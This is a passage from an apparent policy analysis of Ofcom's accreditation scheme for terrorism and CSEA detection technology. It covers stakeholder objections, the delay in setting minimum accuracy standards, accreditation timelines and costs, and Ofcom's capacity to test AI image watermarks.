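Another annex to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out some of the objections with Ofcom's replies. They pulled in different directions:

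- The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime, wanted test data with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal items. It also thought that testing every product on the same data, including real abuse images, could build trust.
- Google wanted developers to choose which measures of accuracy to submit, and said that figures for British users alone might be hard to produce.
- X wanted continuous evaluation, including tests of how the software performed on X itself.
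- Cyacomb, which makes detection software, suggested that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general instead of each product.
- The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, wanted the assessment to include new risks from the software itself, such as weaker encryption.

Ofcom told the crime agency that its advice required no specific dataset or fixed ratio. It told Cyacomb that Parliament would have said so if it had wanted Ofcom to accredit whole kinds of technology, and that such accreditation could undermine the purpose of the standards. It left X's and the Open Rights Group's concerns about particular services to the later decision on whether to issue a notice.

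The result is closer to the flexibility Google wanted than to the comparable tests the crime agency wanted. This does not amount to regulatory capture, because PUBLIC's study gives practical reasons for dropping the independent tests, and Ofcom refused a request from Cyacomb that would have spared developers much of the paperwork. The public still loses, because without common data nobody can rank one product against another.

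### Three years and no notice

Ofcom began preparing for these powers in 2023, the year Parliament passed the Act. Its consultation closed in March 2025, and Ofcom gave its advice 14 months later. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026, nearly three years after the Act.

Ofcom still needs accredited products before it can order a platform to use one. PUBLIC estimated that the accreditation scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up and that each accreditation could take another 4 to 9 months. If the work began only in September 2026, the first product would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. Any preparation Ofcom had already done would shorten this.

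Lack of money probably explains little of the delay. Online companies above a revenue threshold must pay fees to Ofcom, according to its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025), and PUBLIC's highest estimate for running the audit scheme is well under £1 million a year. A larger budget could hardly have shortened the consultation, the five-month feasibility study or the minister's approval. The EU's experts produced their code in about nine months. Like the British standard, it sets no maximum error rate, so the longer British process did not produce a more measurable standard.

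A provenance standard that took three years to write would describe three-year-old watermarking methods. Accreditation could also become outdated during the proposed four-year cycle that PUBLIC's study mentions. The study suggests tying accreditation to a specific version of the software, so that a significant update would need a new assessment. The FCC has a similar rule for modified radio equipment.

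### Whether expertise reduced reliance on industry

Ofcom's own experts produced evidence about watermarks. For accredited technology, however, developers will supply the evidence and an assessor will grade it, so in-house expertise will mainly help Ofcom evaluate industry claims. This is still useful because the rule that misleading evidence scores zero works only if the assessor can recognise that the evidence is misleading. An expert can notice that a test left out dark-skinned faces or older phones, but can't detect a failed test that the developer didn't disclose.

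Ofcom's ability to test a watermark depends more on access than on skill. It could test open watermarking tools without anyone's permission. To test the watermark in a commercial image generator, it would need the company's detector, and the Act as it stood in 2024 gave Ofcom no authority over AI developers as such.

Ofcom could do some auditing without a new law. Companies that sign the EU code must offer free public detectors. If these also work for people in Britain, Ofcom's staff could repeat their 2025 tests on the best-known commercial products and publish the results by company and by type of edit. Ofcom could not punish a company whose marks failed, but Parliament would have British measurements to use if it decided to require marking.
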